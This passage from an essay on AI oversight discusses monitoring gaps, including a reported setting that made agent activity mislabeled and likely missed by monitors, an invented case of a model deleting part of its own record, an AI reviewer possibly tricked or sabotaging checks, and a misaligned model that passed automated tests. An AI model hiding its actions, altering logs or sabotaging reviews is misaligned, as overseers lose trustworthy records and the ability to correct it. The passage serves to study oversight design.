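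The logs may be incomplete. METR found that changing one setting at Anthropic caused the company's software to mislabel its agents' activity, so that the monitoring system would probably miss it. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests, explicitly as speculation, that companies may run internal models with fewer safeguards than the ones they sell. In the invented example, the model had deleted part of its own record. An overseer therefore needs access to the recording system as well as the logs, and preferably a copy of the logs that neither the agents nor the managers can alter.

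Complete logs can also be too long for anyone to read, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found. A company could give its safety committee every log of the incident on the day the directors asked, and they might still be unable to find the relevant part.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that an AI system screen a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations to human inspectors. Government watchdogs in the 1980s did not have this option, because someone had to read a secret file to check it. AI screening could help where a company's main objection is that inspectors would learn its trade secrets. For example, the head of safety could learn that a model had stolen a password without seeing how the company had trained it.

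The proposal's drawback is that someone has to trust the AI reviewer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* acknowledges that outside inspectors would have to confirm that the right review took place every time and that the reviewer was competent, could not be tricked and was not trying to sabotage the check. There is already some reason for doubt. Charnock and colleagues describe a model that Anthropic called "Hacker-Opus", which showed a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect that it was severely misaligned. If a company screened its incident logs with the same kind of test, the head of safety might receive a clean report on a misaligned model because the test had missed the problem. A few people from outside the project would still have to read some of the original logs and choose which ones themselves.
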